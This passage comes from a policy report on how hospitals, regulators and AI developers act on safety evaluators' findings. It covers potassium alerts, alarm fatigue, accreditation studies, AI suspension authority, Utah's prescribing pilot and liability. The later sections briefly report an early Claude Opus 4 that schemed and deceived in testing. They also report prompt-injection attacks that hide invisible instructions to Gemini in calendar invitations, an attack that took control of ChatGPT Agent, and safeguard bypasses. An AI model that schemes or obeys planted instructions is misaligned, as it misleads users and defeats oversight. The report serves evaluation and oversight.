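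In June 2021 ISMP reported the first accidental death in 14 years from a direct injection of the concentrate, according to Health Care Logistics' *Asking These Questions Can Save a Life!* At the earlier rate of at least five a year, about 70 patients would have died in that time. Even if ISMP heard about only one death in ten, it would have received about seven reports, so the decline was probably large. The hospital in the 2021 case kept the vials only in its pharmacy, as the rules required. During a resuscitation, a pharmacist asked for one, and a misunderstanding led someone to inject it undiluted.

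ISMP's share of the credit is hard to measure. Its founders had published reports of medication mix-ups since 1975, and English researchers later cited Cohen's book to explain how the potassium errors happened. But the Commission based its alert on accidents that hospitals had reported to it directly, and some hospitals had acted years earlier. ISMP probably helped make the danger well known among pharmacists, while the Commission gave hospital managers a reason to act.

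There are better measurements from England. On July 23, 2002, the new National Patient Safety Agency sent hospitals in England and Wales its first alert, also about potassium. Hospitals had until October 31 to restrict potassium concentrate to intensive care and similar areas, lock it up, and record its use as they would for a narcotic. In the three months after the deadline, Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues inspected 207 wards and departments in 20 trusts (*Evaluation of the implementation of the alert issued by the UK National*, 2005).

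Only five of the 125 areas without permission to keep the concentrate had any, and only one of those was a general medical ward. Every area that stocked it kept it locked up, though 20 areas had made mistakes in their records. Only 30% of the junior doctors interviewed knew about the alert, but this mattered little because doctors can't pick up the wrong vial by mistake in an area that doesn't stock it.

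The trusts had about six weeks' notice of the inspections, and 17 of the 37 invited did not take part. The study counted vials but did not measure injuries, and it cannot show how many vials the alert removed because nobody had inspected the wards beforehand. Each trust decided which areas could keep the concentrate, so a ward could comply by getting permission. The number of permitted areas ranged from 5 to 27 among large trusts.

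The alert still seems to have made a difference. When it came out, 19 of the 20 trusts had already taken some action on potassium, but only one met all the requirements. Pharmacists said the alert lent authority to changes they had wanted for some time.

The change depended on ready-diluted solutions, which were not always available. One trust waited three months for a supply, and its assistant chief pharmacist warned that without it, staff would go back to the concentrate. A pharmacist also reported that a senior doctor had injected one of the stronger diluted solutions directly into a vein. Hospitals could not fix the confusing containers themselves, and manufacturers have been slow to fix those of other drugs too. Look-alike labels have contributed to up to 29% of the events reported to ISMP's program, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' account of ECRI's 2026 list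 of safety concerns.

### Alarm fatigue

False alarms lead staff to ignore monitors, but hospitals can't remove monitors from the wards as they did potassium. In its first set of goals, in 2003, the Joint Commission told hospitals to improve their alarm systems, but it soon moved this goal into its general standards, where the goal attracted less attention.

ECRI ranked alarms second on its hazard list for 2011 and first on every list from 2012 to 2015. It also helped The Boston Globe search the FDA's accident reports for a 2011 investigation, which counted 216 deaths linked to monitor alarms between 2005 and mid-2010. In October 2011, ECRI, the FDA, the Joint Commission and two professional groups held a national meeting on alarms.

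The Commission published an alert in April 2013 and announced a new safety goal that June. Hospitals had to make alarms a priority by July 2014. By January 2016, they had to train their staff and set policies on matters such as who could change an alarm's settings. This last deadline came about five years after ECRI's 2011 list.

ECRI's contribution is clearer here than ISMP's was with potassium, because ECRI ranked the hazard highly before the goal existed, gave the newspaper analysis and helped bring the organizations together. But the Commission had also received reports of alarm-related deaths, and the newspaper's stories about individual patients probably put more pressure on hospitals than a ranking could.

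In 2012 a cardiac unit at Boston Medical Center silenced minor alarms, gave more serious ones a sound that required a response, and let nurses adjust the limits for each patient. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. This was a single unit with no comparison group, and it made the changes before the new goal, so the goal did not cause the drop.

The national effect is unknown because nobody has good figures on alarm-related deaths before and after 2014. Most hospital staff surveyed in 2016 still considered unnecessary alarms frequent and disruptive, and alarm overload was sixth on ECRI's list for 2020. The goal made hospitals write policies but did not specify which alarms to silence. It could hardly have done so, because a limit that suits a healthy young patient may be dangerous for someone with heart failure.

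### Best practices that hospitals adopt slowly

ISMP surveys hospitals on how far they have adopted its newest best practices. ECRI's *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals* (2026) reports answers from 93 people about 24 recommendations. The share who said their hospital had fully adopted a recommendation ranged from 33% to 79%.

| Recommendation | None | Partial | Full |
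|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from medication errors | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Stop diluting drugs in syringes meant for flushing lines | 6% | 36% | 58% |
| Use injections that come ready to give | 2% | 58% | 40% |
| Watch how staff actually give injections, and correct unsafe habits | 20% | 46% | 34% |
| Let hospitals require a scan of every dose loaded into a drug cabinet | 34% | 17% | 49% |

The recommendation that hospitals learn from their errors scored highest, but it was one of the vaguest, since almost any hospital can say that it does. Ready-made injections cost more and often run short. Some hospitals could not require a scan of every dose because their cabinet's vendor did not offer the option. Respondents described a nursing habit with flush syringes that was hard to break.

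The survey was meant as a baseline for advice issued that year, so low adoption doesn't prove that hospitals ignored it. But some of the advice was much older. ISMP had told nurses in its 2015 guidelines on injections not to dilute drugs in flush syringes, and 11 years later, 42% of respondents said their hospital had not fully stopped the practice.

The true rate is probably worse. The 93 respondents cover less than 2% of American hospitals, and 73% of them worked in hospitals with a medication safety officer. They also reported on their own hospitals, many of which did not watch how staff gave injections.

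ISMP's 2024 survey found a similar gap for tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding but can kill if someone injects it into the spine by mistake. Only 35% of hospitals had fully adopted barcode checks for it in surgical and obstetric areas, and 42% did not use premixed bags at all, which are harder to confuse with other drugs.

### Does accreditation help patients?

If inspectors make hospitals follow good advice, patients in accredited hospitals should do better. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) tested this with records of 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over. It compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state inspectors had reviewed instead.

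| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the researchers' stricter-than-usual threshold for statistical significance. Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those at hospitals with other accreditors. Advisory Board (2018) quotes Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, as saying the result "really makes you worry", given how much faith and money the country had put into accreditation.

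The gap in medical deaths deserves more attention than it got, because if accreditation caused it, accreditation would save one patient in 250. But accredited hospitals tend to be larger and richer, and the researchers could not randomly assign hospitals to a type of inspection. The study also compared two types of inspection, so it can't show what would happen without inspections.

Pellegrini (2019) reasonably argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. Removing potassium from the wards prevented perhaps five to ten deaths a year, far too few to notice among the roughly 400,000 deaths in the BMJ study. His other evidence was weaker. He reported that 79% of 170 articles with statistical analysis favored accreditation or certification, but the count gives good and bad studies equal weight, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

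Accredited hospitals seem better at following procedures. In *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures and the Association With Joint Commission Accreditation*, Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011) found that accredited hospitals were more likely than unaccredited ones to score above 90% on 13 of 16 measures in 2008, such as giving heart-attack patients the right drugs. Most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, which already required the hospitals it accredited to report such measures.

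Evidence from other countries is mixed too. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of research from several countries, found 15 studies in which accreditation was linked to better patient outcomes and five with no effect. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* compared trends before and after accreditation with those at other hospitals and found no significant overall improvement.

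The most convincing evidence that inspections matter comes from comparing death rates during inspections with those just before and after. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* examined 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Because hospitals didn't know when inspectors would arrive, patients admitted that week should have been similar to those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was about one fewer death per 800 patients. It disappeared when the inspectors left, so staff were probably more careful while they were being watched, and the inspections probably had little lasting effect.

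### Grades, employers and insurers

The employers who founded Leapfrog wanted hospitals to adopt a few specific practices, including electronic prescribing and proper staffing of intensive care. Leape and Berwick report that some hospitals changed their practices in response. It is much less clear that the letter grades, which Leapfrog introduced in 2012, have improved care.

No study appears to have tested directly whether a bad rating makes a hospital improve. Two studies instead examined whether the ratings identify good hospitals. *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* found in 2026 that hospitals with better grades tended to have more satisfied patients, but good management could explain both. An older study by Leah Kernisan and colleagues found no link between safety scores and patient deaths at 155 hospitals that had completed Leapfrog's 2006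 survey.

A bad grade also puts less pressure on a hospital that can point to a good one elsewhere. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* compared Leapfrog's grades with Medicare's star ratings for about 2,400 hospitals, counting an A as five stars, a B as four and so on. The two matched only 30% of the time. With the same mix of grades and stars, they would have matched about 24% of the time by chance. The ratings measure somewhat different things, but few patients will know that.

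The best evidence that publicity works comes from an earlier project in Wisconsin. In 2001 an employers' group published ratings of 24 hospitals. Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared these with other hospitals in the state, which received either a private report or none. The publicly rated hospitals, especially those with poor scores, did more to improve their obstetric care. However, the publicly rated hospitals were all in one region, so they may have differed from the others in ways besides publicity. Patients did not noticeably switch hospitals, which suggests that managers were mostly worried about reputation.

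Insurers could change how much they pay for unsafe care. O'Leary complained in 2003 that public insurance paid as much for unsafe care as for safe care, and often more when a mistake led to extra treatment. In 2008 Medicare stopped paying extra for some avoidable complications, including certain infections from catheters. Grace Lee and colleagues studied 398 hospitals and found that these infections were already declining and did not decline faster after the change, perhaps because little money was at stake.

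Malpractice insurers may have done better by asking for something specific. In the 1980s some of them offered American anesthetists lower premiums if they monitored patients' oxygen and carbon dioxide. Such monitoring soon became routine, although the profession was also raising its own standards at the time.

### What makes a finding easy to act on

Four things seem to matter: a specific instruction, a person responsible for carrying it out, an available substitute, and a deadline with a consequence.

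| | Potassium in England, 2002 | American alarm goal, 2014 | Flush syringes, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Take the concentrate off most wards | Set priorities and write policies | Stop diluting drugs in them |
| Responsible person | Usually the chief pharmacist | Hospital leaders | Nobody in particular |
| Substitute | Ready-diluted solutions | No simple one | Ready-made injections, often scarce |
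| Deadline and consequence | Three months, weak consequence | Two deadlines, checked by inspectors | None |
| Result | Nearly all wards complied | National effect unknown | 58% report full adoption by 2026 |

Hospitals faced weaker consequences for ignoring the potassium alert than for ignoring the alarm goal, but the alert had a much clearer result. A specific instruction and a good substitute may therefore matter more than the threat of an inspection. Three cases are too few to settle this, especially since potassium was the easiest of the three problems. Once a pharmacist has removed a vial, hundreds of nurses and doctors can work more safely without having to remember anything.

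The responsible person also needs enough authority. Lowson and colleagues found that the success of a complicated alert largely depended on whether it reached someone who cared about the subject and could get others to act. Liaison officers in senior jobs had less trouble getting replies from managers. A junior administrator can forward an alert about feeding tubes but can't tell doctors to change how they check the tubes.

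An evaluator can't impose consequences on a hospital that ignores its findings, but it can provide most of what else the hospital needs to act on them. A warning to "review your alarm policies" is too vague to be much help. It would be more useful for the evaluator to ask the head nurse of each cardiac unit to count a week's alarms, list the three types that most often need no response, agree on new limits for them with the doctors by a certain date, and then count a week's alarms again. An inspector could ask to see both counts.

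## Getting AI developers and users to act on findings

When an infusion pump has a defect, every hospital that owns one has to find it and repair it or stop using it. If 3,000 hospitals get the warning and 95% of them act on it, 150 still have a dangerous pump. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can correct it for nearly everyone with a single change. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to ChatGPT after three days, whereas the heater that burned the baby in Minneapolis was still in use 14 years after its recall.

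The drawback is that the company under criticism decides whether there is a problem and when the problem is fixed. Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot recommends putting an electrosurgery pad over the shoulder blade. The developer could quickly train the model to answer that question correctly but leave it just as unreliable about other bony areas. The evaluator should therefore retest the model with new questions about the same danger.

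Some users also keep the old model, because developers often let business customers stay on a particular version so that their products don't change unexpectedly. This helps a hospital that has tested that version, but an AI scribe built on it keeps the old fault until the scribe's vendor switches. Contracts that guarantee access to old versions need an exception for serious safety faults.

Nobody can recall a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once people have copied it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. DeepSeek could release a safer model but could not change the copies already on other people's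 computers. A warning about such a model has to reach each deployer separately, as with a medical pump, and there is no list of who has the model.

### Who can switch off a hospital's AI tool?

Hospitals can stop using a vendor's model even though they can't repair it. In November 2026 Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, urged them to answer the question "Who has the authority?" before introducing any AI tool. Health Data Management distinguishes the decisions to override the tool immediately, suspend it across a unit, and bring it back into use.

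Different people should make these decisions. If a sepsis tool rates an obviously ill patient as low-risk, the nurse at the bedside should be able to override it. If it misses three patients in one night, a senior nurse or doctor on duty should be able to suspend it without waiting for a committee. The decision to restart it can wait for someone who has seen how the tool did on a new test and who did not push to buy it.

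Suspending a tool can also harm patients. Staff who have relied on sepsis alerts for two years may check less carefully for the signs themselves, so the hospital needs a backup procedure and should practice it. A drill would also test whether the person with the authority to suspend the tool knows how to do it.

Many nurses seem to lack even the first kind of authority. In a 2024 survey covered by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of patients' outcomes and needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. A nurse can still act on that judgment, but a wrong score may continue to affect staffing or the order in which doctors see patients.

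More recent evidence comes from focus groups with nurses run by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) reports that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. It opens with a nurse who spends a week looking for someone who can override an AI scheduling system. She is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

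After meetings with hospital managers, developers and regulators, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) concluded in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that clear accountability for each clinical AI tool is essential but often lacking. They recommend a searchable inventory that names the person accountable for each tool, and a plan for pausing or retiring each tool in an emergency. They also want the team that oversees a tool to be separate from the team that introduces it, with as few shared members as possible.

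*Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* goes further and proposes a central office that can end a failing project without the consent of the department that started it. This would help remove a mediocre tool that its sponsors want to keep. Hospitals also need someone on duty who can suspend a tool, because the office would not help if one failed at 3 a.m.

### The Joint Commission's AI certification

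In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance for hospitals that covers seven subjects, including governance, monitoring, bias and staff training. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will adjust or validate it on local data. It also advises them to check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that handle paperwork, and to report AI errors anonymously to an independent body such as a Patient Safety Organization.

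The guidance tells hospitals to report errors to their leaders and vendors, but doesn't specify who may switch off a failing tool. CHAI's more detailed playbooks, released in May 2026, apparently address this. According to a summary in the newsletter p4sc4l, they call for named people to receive concerns, defined triggers and deadlines, authority to suspend tools, and a reply to whoever raised the concern.

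The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that it certifies organizations and does not validate individual AI products. Hospitals can apply even if the Commission does not accredit them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

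In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health system, became the first to earn it. Its announcement said the Commission had evaluated its oversight, privacy safeguards, monitoring, handling of risk and bias, staff training, and communication with patients (Hackensack Meridian Health, 2026). The announcement gave no error rates or examples of tools the health system had suspended. Those omissions matter because a hospital could have the right committees and still use an AI scribe that records symptoms patients never reported.

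Evidence on ordinary accreditation suggests that certified hospitals will follow procedures better, but the benefit to patients is much less certain. Hospitals with poor control of their AI also have little reason to apply. The certificate would be more informative if inspectors picked a tool from the inventory, asked a night-shift nurse how to stop it, and timed the answer.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

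A hospital or regulator can also expand an AI system's authority in steps as evidence accumulates. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

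The table shows the chance that each stage would reveal at least one serious error, such as prescribing a cream the patient is allergic to. It assumes one prescription per patient, a reviewer who notices every error, and an illustrative weekly sample of 20.

| True rate of serious errors | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | 64% |
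| 1% | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 2% |

The first stage would quickly expose a very bad system, but it has a 37% chance of missing an error that affects one patient in 100. Even if reviewers find no errors among all 500 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That rate is probably acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause a rash or do nothing, but six serious errors per 1,000 patients would be far too many for a drug such as methotrexate.

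Weekly samples find errors slowly. With 20 checks a week and an error rate of 1%, it would take 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the AI treated 200 patients a week, about 30 would have received a wrong prescription by then. Reviewers could improve the odds by checking more of the riskier cases, such as patients with allergies, instead of sampling at random.

The reviewer's attention matters as much as the sample size. At a 1% error rate, a physician who notices every error has a 63% chance of finding at least one in the first 100 patients, but that chance falls to 39% if the physician notices only half of the errors. Utah could measure the share of errors physicians notice by planting known errors, and a hospital could do the same with AI-read X-rays.

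Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, required physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Counting each class separately is sensible because a system that renews blood-pressure pills safely may still make mistakes with antidepressants. An AI should likewise return to an earlier stage after a major update, because results from the first 500 patients are much weaker evidence about a new model.

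A schedule like Utah's ties permission to evidence only if bad results can delay the next stage, because reaching patient 101 doesn't show that the earlier prescriptions were correct. The state should decide in advance how many errors would require physicians to keep approving every prescription, so that nobody has to negotiate the limit after the company has hired staff and advertised the service.

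### Who is liable when AI harms a patient?

Vendors and hospitals act faster on a warning if ignoring it could cost them money. At present a vendor can often shift that cost to the hospital through an indemnity clause, in which the hospital promises to cover the vendor's losses. Suppose a vendor could fix a known fault in an AI tool for $500,000, and not fixing it would lead to a $2 million settlement. If the vendor would have to pay the settlement, it has a financial reason to fix the fault. But if the hospital has agreed to pay, the vendor saves $500,000 by doing nothing, at least until customers leave.

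In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of American doctors, published a framework that divides responsibility for harm from clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnity clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA's main argument is that doctors don't control much of how hospitals and vendors develop and deploy AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

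In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a tool, the AMA wants that organization to be held responsible for the harm.

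The AMA is right that a doctor often can't check what went into an AI tool's recommendation. For example, the tool might suggest a reasonable-looking treatment based on incomplete laboratory results. In an Alabama wrongful-death case about software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer avoided liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause protects the developer even if doctors have no practical way to spot an error.

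Protecting doctors from lawsuits has its own risks. A radiologist who can't be sued has less reason to look closely at an X-ray that an AI has already read. Protecting only doctors who use the tool "as intended" limits this risk, but vendors write the instructions. The vendor of an AI scribe could require doctors to verify every sentence, then argue after almost any harmful error that the doctor had not used the product as intended. Regulators or courts would have to decide whether a doctor who sees 25 patients a day could realistically follow the instructions.

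The AMA represents doctors, and the other groups also favor rules that suit them. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, quoted in Medical Brief, says that in court the parties may blame one another or rely on contracts that shift liability elsewhere.

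Evaluators can make it easier to settle disputes over who knew about a danger. A vendor that has received a dated hazard report from ECRI cannot plausibly claim that it did not know, and neither can a hospital that received the alert. This gives both a reason to act, but it may also give them a reason to avoid outside tests. Laws that require testing or incident reporting would make ignorance a weaker defense.

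### How developers have responded to outside findings

Developers have sometimes acted on outside findings within days. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws harmless. The center's testers then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself and took control of the agent's computer in about half their attempts. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

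Some findings have led to larger changes. Government testers from the US and Britain found a method that bypassed Anthropic's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had responded by restructuring those safeguards instead of blocking that single method.

Outside criticism has also delayed a release. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, an AI feature that regularly saves screenshots so that a computer's owner can search them later. Security researchers showed that an intruder could easily read the saved information. Microsoft made the feature optional, added encryption and postponed the launch five days before it was due. Recall reached general release in April 2025.

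Credit for a fix is harder to assign when the developer has found the same problem. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. Anthropic had also found similar behavior in its own tests, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

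Before releasing its gpt-oss models with downloadable weights, OpenAI asked outside experts to review its tests of whether someone could retrain the models for dangerous purposes. Its August 2025 report on the models listed which recommendations it had adopted and which it had rejected. This was an unusually clear response to outside advice, and it let readers judge the rejections for themselves, which they can't do when a company only thanks its reviewers.

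Other findings led to no changes, at least at first. In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail told Google that he could hide instructions to its Gemini model in characters people can't see. Such text in a calendar invitation could make Gemini give its user false details about a meeting. Google declined to treat this as a security bug because the attack depended on deceiving people. ChatGPT and Claude had resisted the same trick in his tests, so a defense was evidently possible.

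Publicity alone also failed to stop Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from undressing people in photographs. Researchers and journalists documented many of these images in early January 2026. The company first limited image generation on its social network, X, to paying users. It announced broader restrictions on January 14, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation.

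Developers seem to act fastest when the evaluator can demonstrate the fault and it threatens their own customers. They have more reason to resist when a fix would remove a popular feature, or when they can say the problem is someone else's responsibility. These cases cannot show how often developers act. Several are known mainly because the company announced its fix, and a private warning that a company ignored may never become public.

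Evaluators could make inaction more visible by publishing a list of unresolved findings, with the date they told the developer and the developer's reply. Action against Medical Accidents did something similar with overdue safety alerts in England. Security researchers already set deadlines for fixes; Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. AI evaluators could set a shorter deadline for hosted models that are harming people now. They should be more careful with downloadable models, because publishing a way around the safeguards could help criminals misuse copies that nobody can fix.

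### Buyers, insurers and laws

Buyers can press AI vendors to act on findings without waiting for new legislation. A hospital may keep a pump for ten years, but it can often cancel an AI subscription within a year or two. It could refuse to renew unless the vendor agrees to pass on serious safety findings, fix the problems by a set date, and charge nothing while the tool is suspended. This threat is less effective if the tool is built into the hospital's records system, because dropping it would be expensive.

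Small buyers have much less influence. A presentation for community health centers from CHCANYS, their New York State association, lists limited power to negotiate with vendors among their difficulties. These centers could use a standard contract written by ECRI or a purchasing group, which would show a vendor that hundreds of customers wanted the same terms. But even a large hospital system has little influence over a developer if it uses the developer's model only through a scribe company.

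Insurers can ask for specific changes, as they did when they offered anesthetists lower premiums for monitoring patients' oxygen. An insurer could give a discount to hospitals that test their AI scribes after every update. But insurers can also exclude AI from their policies altogether, and standard wording for excluding generative AI became available to American business insurers in January 2026. An exclusion may make a hospital more cautious about buying AI, but the hospital still won't know what to fix. The AMA's proposal for compulsory insurance would prevent AI companies from going without cover, though insurers would still need good test results to set premiums.

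The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a specific danger across the EU. If a developer ignores an evaluator's warning, the evaluator could take its evidence to that panel.

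California's SB 53 gives outside findings a less direct role. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If an evaluator found such a statement, the state's attorney general could investigate and seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the White House accord has no penalty.

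The EU's AI Act will also require an organization that uses a "high-risk" AI system to suspend it and inform the provider if the organization has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health or safety. The EU has postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest. Hospitals that want someone on the night shift to have the power to suspend a system will have to grant it themselves.
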